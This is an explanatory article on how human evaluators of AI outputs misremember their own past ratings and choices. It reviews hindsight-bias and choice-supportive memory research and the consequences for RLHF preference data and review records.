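# Errors in human feedback on AI that go unnoticed because evaluators misremember their own judgments

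## How a rating error can leave no evidence

Human feedback on AI consists of people's judgments about an AI system's output. A person may pick the better of two answers, score a summary, mark a piece of code as working or broken, or estimate how likely a factual claim is to be true. Developers use these judgments to train models and to help decide whether a model is fit for release. The people who make them may be called raters, annotators, evaluators or reviewers, and their work ranges from quick comparisons on a crowdwork site, which take a few seconds, to slow readings by a specialist.

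Many kinds of rating error leave evidence. A careless rater disagrees with careful ones, and a badly worded instruction tends to produce an odd pattern across a whole batch. Another kind of error arises when raters later misremember what they first thought or chose. The false memory tends to fit what they now know or prefer, so they see no conflict between their earlier judgment and their present one. Nobody else sees a conflict either, unless someone kept a record of the earlier judgment and checks it.

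### From a person's judgment to a trained model

An organisation's feedback pipeline is the process by which it collects, stores, checks and uses human judgments. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. Next, people rank or compare several of the model's answers to each prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, developers adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from a reference model. Companies usually keep updating the preference data, test prompts and reward models, so they discuss old judgments repeatedly.

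The records used to train AI on human feedback keep very little information about the people who gave it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a process in which three annotators compare each pair of answers and developers discard pairs on which fewer than 70% agree, which with three annotators means keeping only unanimous choices. For each remaining pair, they keep the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. This record, called a preference label, has no field for who chose, when, or how sure they were. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. Several major open-source projects asked raters for graded answers, one of them on a scale from −4 to 4, but *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) points out that the training step reduced these to two or three categories.

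The reward model then turns labels into scores, usually by a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a one-half probability of being preferred, and when one leads by a point, its probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the stored labels as probable as possible, and it treats a label that records the wrong preference the same as a correct one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) observes that the usual practice rests on the strong assumption that a preference does not depend on who gives it or how someone asks for it, so one annotation per pair is enough.

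Teams check stored ratings before using them for training. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. The teams typically design the task, collect the annotations, assess their quality, and then either improve them or settle on a final set. The main measure of quality is agreement between raters, which compares a rater's judgments with other people's but not with the rater's own earlier judgments.

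Besides training a reward model, an evaluator's scores may inform a decision to release a model, or an inquiry after a released model has failed. In those settings, people can learn of a judgment through conversation as well as from a database, so what people remember of it starts to matter.

### Misremembering, forgetting and changing one's mind

Hindsight bias is the most studied of several ways in which people get their own past judgments wrong. Once people know how something turned out, they think it was easier to predict than it had seemed beforehand. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes more than one form of it: people may feel that the event had to happen, feel that they knew it would, or misremember what they said about it beforehand. Misremembering matters most for stored ratings, and researchers can measure it only by comparing what a person recalls with a record of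 their earlier answer.

Choice-supportive misremembering can occur even when a person learns nothing new after choosing. Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, use the term for misremembering the options in a way that boosts the chosen one or demotes the rejected ones. A rater who preferred the longer of two answers might later recall that it contained the correct date, when the date was actually in the answer they rejected.

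In after-the-fact rationalization, people sincerely explain a judgment by considerations that did not produce it. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu recounts, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the rightmost over the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position; they talked about differences between the stockings. A preference label can therefore accurately record a rater's choice while the written justification beside it misstates the reasons for it.

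Hindsight bias differs from ordinary forgetting, although forgetting often comes first. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who guesses that a piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88, and then recalls having guessed 80. People who forget their guess but never learn the right answer also misreport it, but their errors fall both towards the truth and away from it. Over many ratings, such errors add noise and largely cancel out. Hindsight bias shifts recalled answers towards the outcome, so collecting more ratings does not remove it. According to Bernstein and colleagues, most researchers think this shift happens when people fail to retrieve their original answer and reconstruct it using what they now know.

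An honest change of mind is not an error. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees said that while coding data, "your understanding of the construct will change." A rater who says "I used to prefer the first answer, and now I prefer the second" has reported both judgments correctly. According to Roese and Vohs, new knowledge is useful when people apply it to present and future decisions, but misleading when they apply it to what someone could have known earlier.

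In practice, a change of mind and a false memory of the original view often occur together, as in an experiment reported in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018). Students with firm views on whether spanking is an effective form of discipline rated them on a nine-point scale. Some seven to eleven weeks later, they read a one-sided article, gave their view again, and tried to recall their original answer. Answers were scored so that low numbers meant an extreme view. Students who read an article against their position moved from an average of 2.23 to 4.02 and recalled having started at 3.58. Changing their minds was legitimate, but their recollection was wrong, and much closer to their new view than to their original one. The passage of time alone does not seem to explain the error, since students who read an article supporting their position moved only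 from 2.06 to 2.48 and recalled having started at 2.48.

When a label changes, someone needs both the old label and the rater's account of what it was to tell whether the rater changed their mind or misremembered.

### What the record holds

Whether anyone can catch a false recollection depends on what the pipeline stored and when. Three situations are worth keeping apart.

If the database still holds the rater's original label and only the rater's memory has drifted, training is safe from this particular error, because the reward model is fitted to the label. The harm comes when somebody relies on recollection instead of the record. For example, a team lead might interview raters about a batch of low scores and rewrite the guidelines around their answers, or an incident review might ask evaluators whether they had doubts before release. Reviewers who know the outcome are also poor judges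 of such testimony. A commentary printed with *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper that helped to found this field, quotes a warning that such reviewers tend to simplify the problem the practitioners faced and underrate its uncertainties. Still, this error is recoverable, because someone can look up the original label.

An overwritten label can be more misleading than a missing one, because it can appear to confirm the rater's mistake. The rater or a colleague may edit a label for legitimate reasons, since revision is a normal part of quality control. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, describes a project in which human annotators edited and verified the attributes attached to preference pairs to improve them. But if a rater changes a label in the mistaken belief that they had meant the other answer all along, and the tool doesn't keep the previous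 value, the database will match the false memory. An auditor who compares the two will find perfect agreement.

In *EduPanel* (2026), by contrast, twelve experts scored teaching videos without help and then revised their scores with an AI assistant, some of whose scores the researchers had deliberately falsified. The researchers kept the unaided scores and computed a separate consensus from them, dropping the highest and lowest score for each item. This gave them a human baseline that the assistant could not have influenced.

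In the remaining situation, no original rating exists because nobody asked for one until the outcome was known. A company might ask a reviewer to judge an AI agent's plan after the plan has failed, or a user might rate a piece of generated code after it has crashed. These are hindsight ratings, as opposed to foresight ratings, which a person gives before learning how things turned out. Even a database that preserves a hindsight rating perfectly and logs every edit can't show what the reviewer would have thought a day earlier. The reviewer has no earlier rating to misremember, but may well misjudge what they would have said. Better storage does not help, and the only remedy is to ask for the rating before the outcome is known. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people evaluate chatbot answers, took a similar precaution by having its analysts assess the answers themselves before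 interpreting the evaluators' feedback, and gave hindsight as the reason.

### A forecast of 60%, remembered as 40%

Suppose a reviewer reads an AI answer to a factual question and estimates a 60% chance that it is right. The answer turns out to be wrong. When a colleague later asks for the original estimate, the reviewer remembers saying 40%, and so no longer remembers having thought the answer was probably right.

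A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether the answer was right or wrong.

Actual forecast: (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36

Remembered forecast: (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16

The reviewer's real estimate was 60 points away from the result, which is worse than a 50 percent guess, but the estimate they remember was only 40 points away, which is better than one. The error also makes the reviewer look better calibrated than they were, meaning that their stated confidence seems to match how often they are right more closely than it did.

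The 20-point shift is invented, but its direction is consistent with research. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* found that people's memory of how confident they had been before a task had moved towards their actual performance. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* scores the bias much as the example does, as recalled confidence minus initial confidence, with the sign reversed when the answer was wrong. The reviewer would get +0.20, but nobody could calculate that score without the initial 60%.

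Over many answers, the distortion can also make a reviewer seem more discerning than they were. Suppose a reviewer gives each of a hundred answers a 60% chance of being right, and 40 turn out to be right and 60 wrong. The average squared error is 0.28, and the estimates don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since they are all the same. Now suppose each remembered estimate drifts 20 points towards the outcome, to 80% for the right answers and 40% for the wrong ones. The average squared error falls to about 0.11, and the reviewer seems to have been able to tell right answers from wrong ones but to have been too cautious. The reviewer would naturally conclude that they should trust their hunches more, which is close to the opposite of what the original estimates justify.

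A reviewer who sees the 0.36 might ask what made a false answer look convincing, perhaps its fluent tone or a plausible citation, but one who remembers 40% has little reason to ask and so doesn't learn from the error. Fischhoff argued more generally that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them test their rules of judgment very weakly, and so find little reason to change them. There is some evidence of harm outside the laboratory. *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance* reports that among 85 investment bankers, the more biased ones performed worse, although this correlation doesn't establish that the bias was the cause.

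Whether anyone can detect the error depends on the record. If the 60% is still in the database, anyone can recompute the 0.36. If the reviewer has changed the entry to 40%, the official score is 0.16. If the company asked for an estimate only after the answer had failed, the reviewer may in good faith give 40% as what they would have said, and there is no earlier figure to contradict it.

Raters generally cannot flag the problem themselves, because the revised memory feels just like the original. Fischhoff found his judges largely unaware that knowing the outcome had altered their view, though replications of that paper are mixed (FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success and two failures). Bernstein and colleagues cite several studies in which the bias persisted despite an explicit warning. Wolfe and Williams note that the answer to any question like "has your estimate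 changed?" is only as accurate as the rater's memory of the starting point. The reviewer compares today's 40% with a remembered 40% and truthfully reports no change.

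## People who misremember their own predictions and guesses

Since 1972, psychologists have compared people's memories of their own judgments with records made at the time. They have mostly studied predictions about public events and answers to quiz questions, and more recently choices people made only minutes earlier.

### Predictions about President Nixon's trips

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested how well people remember their own predictions, using Richard Nixon's visits to China in February 1972 and Moscow that May. Before a trip, students at two Israeli universities rated how likely each of fifteen possible outcomes was, from 0% to 100%. The outcomes for China included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the United States opening a permanent mission in Peking without granting diplomatic recognition. Those for Moscow included an agreement on a joint space programme.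 Nobody told the students that they would later have to remember their answers.

After the trip, the researchers gave the students the same questionnaire with the items reordered and asked them to give the same probabilities again. They told students who couldn't remember a figure to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. In a last questionnaire, they asked whether each event had happened. The students often disagreed with one another and with press reports, so Fischhoff and Beyth scored each student against what that student believed had happened.

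One class predicted the outcomes of the China trip on 20 February and recalled its predictions on 5 March. Another did the same for the Moscow trip on 23 May and 6 June. A larger class made predictions about both trips in February and recalled them in June. In October, the researchers mailed questionnaires about the Moscow trip to students who had missed the second session. About 120 people both made predictions and recalled them.

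For each student, the researchers counted how many recalled probabilities had moved towards the outcome and how many had moved away from it, whatever the size of the move. Overall, the moves towards the outcome were in the majority for about two-thirds of the students. For events that students believed had happened, the share was about three-quarters. For events they believed had not happened it was only 57%, which could easily be chance. The delay mattered too, as these shares of students show:

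| | About two weeks between prediction and recall | Several months between prediction and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Events the student believed had happened | 67% | 84% |
| Events the student believed had not happened | 64% | 51% |

Later accounts, such as one by the Center for the Study of Intelligence, quote the 84%, the largest figure in the table. It is a share of people and doesn't measure how far their memories had moved. The difference between 67% and 84% is also borderline statistically significant.

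The 51% figure includes one class in which the pattern reversed. Among students who made predictions about both trips in February, about 60% tended to remember giving *higher* probabilities than they had to events that never happened. Fischhoff and Beyth offer two guesses about why. One is that the trips produced fewer concrete results than many observers had expected, so some of the non-events were surprises that people noticed and remembered. The other is that in February either trip might still have fallen through, which would have lowered all the original estimates, but by June that doubt was hard to recall.

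The false memories made the past look less surprising. Students believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But almost none of the events they remembered rating below 30% had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a person who gave an event a 30% chance, saw it happen, and now remembers having said 50%. This person may resolve to be better prepared for the next event that looks 50% likely, and so be surprised again by one that looks 30% likely.

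### Two designs and a way to measure the shift

The Nixon study used the memory design, in which each person answers before the outcome and again after it, so researchers can measure each participant's error. In the hypothetical design, each person answers only once. One group judges a situation without knowing how it ended, while another group learns the ending and tries to answer as if they hadn't. The bias is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

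Fischhoff used the hypothetical design in the 1975 paper. Students read a short account of an event, such as the fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probabilities of four possible endings. Some groups also read a sentence naming one ending as the true one, which was false for most of these groups. On average, students gave the ending they had read a probability 10.8 percentage points higher than students who had read no ending gave it. In another experiment, Fischhoff told readers to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the gap fell only to 9.2 points. When people who knew an ending guessed how other students had answered without knowing it, the gap was 8.7 points. A manager faces a similar task when judging what an evaluator should have foreseen.

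As part of their study, Fischhoff and Beyth asked 64 students who had made no predictions what they would have predicted before the trips, and compared their answers with the typical predictions of students who had. Over 60% of the 64 gave answers that leaned towards what had happened, about the same share as among the students who had made predictions. Writing down a forecast apparently did little to stop the outcome from distorting people's later memory of it.

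A team that has stored foresight ratings can run the memory comparison and measure how far a particular reviewer's memory has drifted. If it has only hindsight ratings, it can run only the hypothetical comparison, which can show that reviewers who know the outcome judge differently from those who don't, but not how far any one reviewer is off.

In the memory design, a simple index expresses how far a recalled answer has moved:

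shift = (recalled − original) / (outcome − original)

A shift of 0 means the person recalled their original answer exactly, and a shift of 1 means they recalled the outcome as their own answer. A negative value means the memory moved away from the outcome. In the piano example, the true answer was 88 keys and the remembered answer moved from 50 to 80, so the shift is 30/38, or 0.79. For the reviewer whose 60% became 40%, the shift is (40 − 60)/(0 − 60), or 0.33.

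Fischhoff and Beyth didn't use this index, but they fitted straight lines to the typical recalled probability at each level of original prediction, and those lines imply values for it:

| Original prediction | Recalled, if the event seemed to have happened | Shift | Recalled, if it seemed not to have happened | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 0.52 | 20% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.45 | 39% | 0.23 |
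| 80% | 84% | 0.18 | 57% | 0.28 |

These values probably overstate the effect of knowing the outcome. The students' predictions were fairly accurate, so the events that happened were mostly ones that people in general had thought likely. A student who had forgotten an unusually low figure for such an event, and estimated again from general knowledge, would have given a figure closer to the outcome without being influenced by it.

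Later researchers dealt with this problem by adding control items. *Explaining individual differences in cognitive processes underlying hindsight bias* (Coolin, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2015) describes a version in which people answer quiz questions, such as how long the Nile is, then learn the correct answers to half of them and try to recall all their original answers. Hindsight bias is how much more their recalled answers shift on the questions whose answers they learned than on the rest. If the average shift were 0.30 on the first group and 0.10 on the second, knowing the answers would account for 0.20.

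When the original answer is close to the truth, a small memory error can produce a large index value. For example, someone who guessed that a piano has 86 keys and recalled guessing 80 has a shift of −3. The index also can't describe a single preference label, because a person's memory of a choice between two options is either right or wrong. For choices, the nearest equivalent is to compare how often people correctly recall those that turned out well and those that turned out badly.

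### Guesses misremembered within minutes

Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *I would not have done that*, using three experiments with 500 people in total. Participants recalled their choices only minutes after making them, rather than weeks or months later as in the Nixon study, and the researchers paid them to remember accurately.

In the first experiment, 300 people played a game on a grid of 36 squares. They had to uncover all the black squares while touching as few white ones as possible. Each white square they touched counted as a miss and lost them a point. After four rounds, the researchers announced a bonus round. Players would see the first board again, now with the black squares marked, and could earn $2 by repeating their original guesses in order, including the misses. They averaged 13.78 misses in round 1 but only 8.61 in the replay, which began a median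 of 2 minutes 13 seconds after round 1 ended.

To check whether players had cut the replay short just to finish sooner, the researchers asked a separate group of 49 people, before any replay, how many misses they had made. Their average answer was 7.29, and the true average was 12.49.

The experiment's main prediction failed. Half the players had symmetrical boards in rounds 2 to 4 and learned to exploit the pattern. By round 4 they made 7.83 misses, against 12.01 for the others. Sawa and colleagues expected them to remember round 1 as if they had already known about the symmetry, and so to recall fewer misses than the other group. But the two groups recalled almost the same number, 8.33 and 8.89, and the difference was well within chance. One possible reason is that the replay showed everybody where the black squares were, so knowing about the symmetry added little.

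Players were only partly aware that their reconstructions were too favorable. When asked to compare the two rounds, 60% said they had touched fewer white squares in the replay than in the original game. But those who thought they had touched the same number had touched 4.91 fewer in the replay, and those who thought they had touched more had matched their original total.

A good game also involves fewer clicks than a bad one, so players may have forgotten some of their actions, good or bad. The second experiment avoided this problem by having participants make one choice per trial. On each of 60 trials, 100 people chose one of three boxes, each labelled with a noun and the number of items inside. One box held gems, which earned points, and the other two held worthless stones. After each choice, participants saw what all three boxes contained. They then went through the same 60 trials again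 and tried to repeat their choices. They repeated 66% of them, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They recalled 70% of the choices that had won gems and 63% of those that had not.

The boxes also followed a hidden rule, which allowed a better test of whether later learning distorts memory. For each participant, one of the three positions never held gems. People gradually learned to avoid it, although only 22% mentioned any regularity when asked at the end. If they had remembered their choices accurately, the replay would have shown the same gradual learning, but they avoided the empty position from about the first trial, as if they had always known the rule. The overall rate of choosing that position hardly changed, from 25% in the original game to 24% in the replay, so the evidence for distortion is mostly the flatter learning curve.

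In the third experiment, another 100 people played a 50-trial version. The researchers told them the rule before the replay and marked the box that had held the gems during it. This made it easy to claim successes deliberately, so if people had been doing that, the bias should have grown. Instead, they recalled 69% of their correct choices and 62% of their incorrect ones, much as before. This time the replay also reproduced the gradual learning. Sawa and colleagues take this to mean that the distortion is largely unconscious, and that people can partly correct for it once they can see the answer. The evidence for the correction is weaker than it may sound, because it rests on a difference that was significant in one experiment and not in the other.

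Participants in the third experiment also rated their confidence in each recollection on a scale from guessing to fully confident. Their ratings averaged about 61 when they were right and 47 when they were wrong, so confidence was somewhat useful for judging accuracy. But among correct recollections, they were more confident about having found gems (64) than stones (59). Keeping only the recollections people feel sure of would therefore overrepresent successes.

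### Why the recalled answer moves

People may misremember their original answer because learning the outcome damages their memory of it. Most researchers favour another explanation, that people forget their answer and reconstruct it. The two are hard to tell apart because in both cases people recall an answer closer to the outcome than the one they gave.

In 1998, Erdfelder and Buchner separated harm to memory from biased reconstruction with a statistical model called a multinomial processing tree. As Coolin and colleagues explain, the model treats recall as a sequence of steps, each with a probability. A person first tries to retrieve the original answer and succeeds with probability r_C on control questions and r_E on questions whose correct answer they have since learned. If learning the answer harms the memory, r_E will be lower than r_C, and the difference r_C − r_E is called recollection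 bias. People who fail to retrieve their answer must reconstruct it, and the model estimates the probability b that the correct answer biases their reconstruction towards it. Another parameter covers people who give the correct answer as their original one.

Recollection bias is small. Coolin and colleagues cite a review of eleven studies in which it averaged .03, meaning that the share of original answers people retrieved was 3 percentage points higher when they had not seen the correct ones. It was larger in studies where some people learned the answers and others didn't. Most of the bias can come from reconstruction even if the original memories are nearly undamaged. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that people retrieve 40% of their answers on control questions and 37% on questions whose correct answers they have seen, and that half of their reconstructions are biased. They then have to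 reconstruct 63% of their answers to the questions whose correct answers they have seen, and about 32% of all their answers to those questions are biased.

Dehn and Erdfelder (1998), in *What kind of bias is hindsight bias?*, tried to create conditions in which learning the correct answer would damage people's memory of their own estimates. They had people process their estimates less deeply, and made the estimates harder to distinguish from the correct answers. Shallower processing made people forget more, but learning the correct answer still did not affect how often they recalled their own estimates. This counts against the idea that the correct answer overwrites the original one in memory, at least for quiz questions.

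Two detailed models from the early 2000s describe how people might reconstruct their earlier answers. Both assume that an outcome changes the knowledge surrounding a question. In SARA (selective activation, reconstruction and anchoring), people answer by drawing a sample of related facts from memory. An outcome strengthens the facts that fit it and steers the search towards them, so a second attempt draws on a different sample and ends up nearer the outcome. In RAFT (reconstruction after feedback with take the best), people choose between options by checking cues in order of usefulness and deciding on the first one that separates the options. Feedback fills in cues they had been unsure of. Suppose someone guesses that town B is larger than town A, without knowing whether A has an airport. On learning that A is larger, they assume that it probably has one. When they later try to recall their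 guess, they repeat the comparison, the airport now counts in A's favour, and they conclude that they must have said A.

This account predicts that people's memories of their own guesses can shift even on questions whose answers they never learned, provided they learn something about the subject. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, 2023) reports the bias in people who learned the true values only of *other* objects in the same domain. Their estimates for new objects also improved, so the useful learning and the false memories seem to have the same source.

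The mistakes in Sawa and colleagues' box game also look like reconstructions. When people had chosen the box with the gems but later recalled a different one, they could name either of two wrong boxes, one of which was in the position that never held gems. With no bias they would have named that box half the time, but they named it only 40% of the time in the second experiment and 38% in the third. Across all misremembered choices, people named the higher-numbered of the two remaining boxes about 65% of the time. They had also generally preferred high numbers when they first played, since a box with more gems was worth more. Sawa and colleagues suggest that people who can't remember what they chose may choose again and report the result. This works well as long as they still decide the same way, but fails when they have learned something since the original choice.

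A rough calculation shows that a modest amount of choosing again would explain the difference in recall between successes and failures. Suppose people truly remember a share m of their choices, whether or not they won gems, and otherwise guess, picking the gem box with probability g and splitting the rest evenly between the other two. The second experiment's results then give two equations:

m + (1 − m)g = 0.70

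m + (1 − m)(1 − g)/2 = 0.63

The solution is m = 0.48 and g = 0.42, so people may have remembered only about half of their choices and chosen the gem box on 42% of the rest, instead of the 33% expected by chance. The calculation assumes that successes are no easier to remember than failures, which may be wrong.

People may also misremember because they want to have been right. Sawa and colleagues mention research by Chew, Huang and Zhao (2020) in which people recalled their answers to an IQ test several months later. They remembered their answers as more accurate than they had been, and sometimes said they had never seen questions they had got wrong. This is hard to explain without some wish to look good. But that wish can't explain the errors in the analysis of forgotten gems, where people misremembered a success as a failure and the invented failure still followed their current habits.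 Roese and Vohs argue that motives mostly affect whether people feel they could have foreseen an event, and have less influence on what they remember saying about it. For stored ratings, reconstruction is therefore the more likely source of error, and it would affect even raters with no reputation at stake.

### How large the effect is, and when it shrinks or reverses

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of r = .17 between knowing the outcome and the judgments people gave, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of d = .39 (95% confidence interval .36 to .42), where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The 1991 figure converts to a d of about .35, so the two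 estimates roughly agree. An effect of .39 would put the average judgment of people who know the outcome above about 65% of the judgments of people who don't.

More recent figures are less complete. The successful replication of Fischhoff's 1975 work in FORRT's list had 890 participants and found a larger effect (d = .60) in the experiment where people tried to ignore what they knew. *Age differences in hindsight bias* (2019) pooled nine studies that used the multinomial model, with 366 younger and 368 older adults. Older adults retrieved fewer of their original answers, so they reconstructed them more often, and the correct answer was more likely to distort their reconstructions. The correct answer impaired retrieval about equally in both groups.

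We can't use these averages to calculate how many points someone's memory of a stored rating would drift. As Roese and Vohs note, researchers long treated the memory and hypothetical designs as measuring the same thing, and the standard deviation behind d depends on the task. Still, a small average effect can matter for decisions. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that hindsight bias might change the decisions of as few as 0% of people or as many as 7% to 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

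Both meta-analyses also found larger effects for almanac questions, which are factual questions like the one about the Nile. In Guilbault and colleagues' data, neutral outcomes produced more bias than good or bad ones, which again suggests that people don't need a personal stake to show the bias. Estimating whether a chatbot's factual claim is true looks more like answering an almanac question than like predicting what a president will do, so these ratings may be among the more vulnerable.

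Whether expertise protects people is unclear. The 1991 analysis found less bias among people familiar with the task, but the 2004 one, which according to Roese and Vohs used more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation. Guilbault and colleagues found that deliberate attempts to reduce the bias made no difference on average, but Roese and Vohs single out one technique as consistently effective: having people explain how things could have turned out otherwise. Both findings can be right if the average includes many methods that don't work, such as simply warning people. Physicians who gave a reason for each of several competing diagnoses showed less bias about the correct one, though still some. It seems best to ask for only two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of more may conclude that the actual outcome was inevitable. A stronger memory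 of the original answer also helps. People who thought about a question more elaborately when they first answered it showed less bias later.

A bad outcome can shrink or even reverse hindsight bias, especially when people feel responsible for it. After a failure at work, someone may protect their self-esteem by insisting that nobody could have seen it coming. Bystanders to a disappointing result, such as the losing side's voters in an election, tend to say it was foreseeable. An evaluator who approved a model that later failed might therefore recall fewer doubts than they had, while a colleague who had no part in the decision might recall more. Surprise can also increase or reduce the bias. According to Roese and Vohs, a surprising outcome increases it only if people find a satisfying explanation for what happened.

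Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues, who concluded that the field had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. They asked 351 scientists presenting conference posters how expected their results had been. Many scientists register their predictions in advance partly to guard against the bias, yet those who had done so rated their results as no more or less expected than the others did. The study, however, only measured how expected the results seemed afterwards, and did not compare anyone's memory with an earlier prediction.

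### What may be inferred about people who rate AI

None of these experiments asked people to recall their ratings of AI outputs. The participants predicted news events, answered quiz questions or played games, so any claim about people who rate AI outputs is an inference from other tasks. Testing how well raters recall their own ratings, with the outcome revealed for only some items, would provide direct evidence.

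The inference is strongest for quick choices. Sawa and colleagues recruited participants from Prolific, where AI researchers also find annotators, and had them make a long series of brief choices between labelled options, which is similar to comparing pairs of chatbot answers for an hour. In the box game, people misremembered about a third of their choices within minutes, although they knew they would be rewarded for accuracy. Annotators who have judged hundreds of pairs would probably remember a smaller share and have to reconstruct more. But a specialist who spends half an hour on one answer and writes a justification may well remember the verdict, because such elaborate processing reduces the bias.

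The comparison is weaker when raters don't later learn anything comparable to an outcome. When a rater chooses between two summaries, there is usually no correct answer to learn later, and a rater who hears nothing more about an item has no new information to distort their memory of it. Ordinary forgetting would still make their recollections unreliable, but there would be less reason to expect errors in a particular direction.

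However, raters may learn other things, such as which answer the majority preferred, what label an expert gave, or that the guidelines have changed halfway through a project. If people recall past choices partly by choosing again, new guidelines could change what raters remember about old items, even those nobody has discussed with them since. For example, if a team decides in its third week that raters should penalise overconfident answers, a rater who later tries to recall a label from the first week may apply the new rule without noticing and report having penalised overconfidence from the start. The box players made a similar error when they remembered avoiding the bad position before they had learned to avoid it.

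## Memory that favours the option a person chose

Choosing between two options can bias people's memory in favour of the one they picked, even if they learn nothing new afterwards. This choice-supportive memory matters for AI feedback because teams often ask raters to pick one of two responses and then say what was good or bad about each.

### Which roommate had the bad table manners?

In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) asked students to choose between two job candidates, two blind dates or two roommates. In the roommate version, each option had five good and five bad features. One roommate came from England, was rarely in a bad mood and sometimes bragged about their parents' wealth. The other came from California, had many interests and had poor table manners. After 5 or 45 minutes of unrelated questionnaires, the students saw the features again in random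 order, mixed with a few new ones. They said whether each belonged to the first option, the second or neither.

The researchers first calculated how far each student's answers leaned towards one option, which they called A:

lean towards A = (share of good features attributed to A + share of bad features attributed to B) − (share of bad features attributed to A + share of good features attributed to B)

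In an invented example, a student attributes 7 of the 10 good features to A and 3 to B, and 4 of the 10 bad features to A and 6 to B. The lean is (0.7 + 0.6) − (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.6. A student with a perfect memory would get 0, because each roommate had five features of each kind. The researchers then subtracted the average lean of everyone who had seen the same options and divided by the standard deviation. If the average were 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.5, this student would get (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 1.0. The researchers reversed the sign for students who had chosen B, so this student's asymmetry score is +1.0 if they chose A and −1.0 if they chose B.

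Subtracting the average corrects for any difference in how easy the two roommates' good points were to remember. If everyone's memory favours A regardless of their choice, the asymmetry scores average out to zero. The score therefore measures whether people who chose differently also remember differently, not how accurately they remember.

| Task | Students | Delay | All features | Good features | Bad features |
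|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a job candidate | 142 | 5 min | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Choose a blind date | 75 | 45 min | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| Choose a roommate | 77 | 45 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Choose a roommate (second group) | 172 | 5 min | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Reject a roommate | 207 | 5 min | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

In every group, the average score for all features was significantly above zero. In the second roommate group, which split almost evenly between the two options, a score of 0.44 means that the memories of students who chose different options differed by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. The bias came mostly from good features. Students remembered the bad ones better, so they probably guessed less about them. When students recognised a feature, they attributed it to the correct option between 74% and 95% of the time, depending on the task and on whether the feature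 was good or bad.

Mather and colleagues concluded that at least part of the bias arises at recall. People who can't remember which option a feature came from use their choice as a clue. They reason that they presumably chose the better option, so an attractive feature probably belonged to it. Students may also have paid more attention to the good points of the option they were about to choose, but that can't explain all of the bias. In two of the four choice groups, the bias also appeared for features that had described neither option, which students couldn't have paid attention to beforehand.

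### Memory follows the choice people think they made

If that account is right, memory should favour whichever option people *believe* they chose. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, tested this with 80 students, who each made five choices and took a surprise memory test two days later. The students misremembered 73 of the 400 choices (18%), and 50 of them got at least one wrong. The asymmetry score in favour of the option they believed they had chosen averaged 0.28 when they remembered their choice correctly and 0.56 when they were mistaken. Both averages are clearly above zero, but the difference between them could be chance.

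The biased memory might have caused the mistaken belief, though. Someone who vividly remembers one car's dent and rattling may conclude that they rejected it. To rule this out, Henkel and Mather planted the belief themselves. In their second experiment, 61 students returned after a week and received a questionnaire for each choice, on which the researchers had circled the option the student had supposedly picked. The circle was right for two of the choices the researchers analysed and wrong for the other two. They dropped 13 students who said they had chosen something else or gave no reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Among the other 48, the score in favour of the circled option was 0.47 after true reminders and 0.50 after false ones.

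Because the doubters were dropped, these scores describe people who accepted the false reminder, but only four of the 61 had objected to one. The 48 students who remained also claimed to remember making the false choices about as clearly as the real ones (3.3 and 3.5 on a five-point scale). They remembered features that fitted the supposed choice more vividly than features that didn't, even when the features had appeared in neither description. So if a rater feels they remember a response clearly, that is weak evidence that the memory is right. People also defend choices they never made in experiments on choice blindness, where the researcher secretly swaps the chosen option for the rejected one.

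This bias complicates the use of stored labels to correct raters' memories. Suppose an annotation tool shuffles which response appears on the left, and a bug later marks the wrong one as "your choice". A rater who has to explain the label may accept it, remember good points about the marked response, and so appear to confirm that the label is right.

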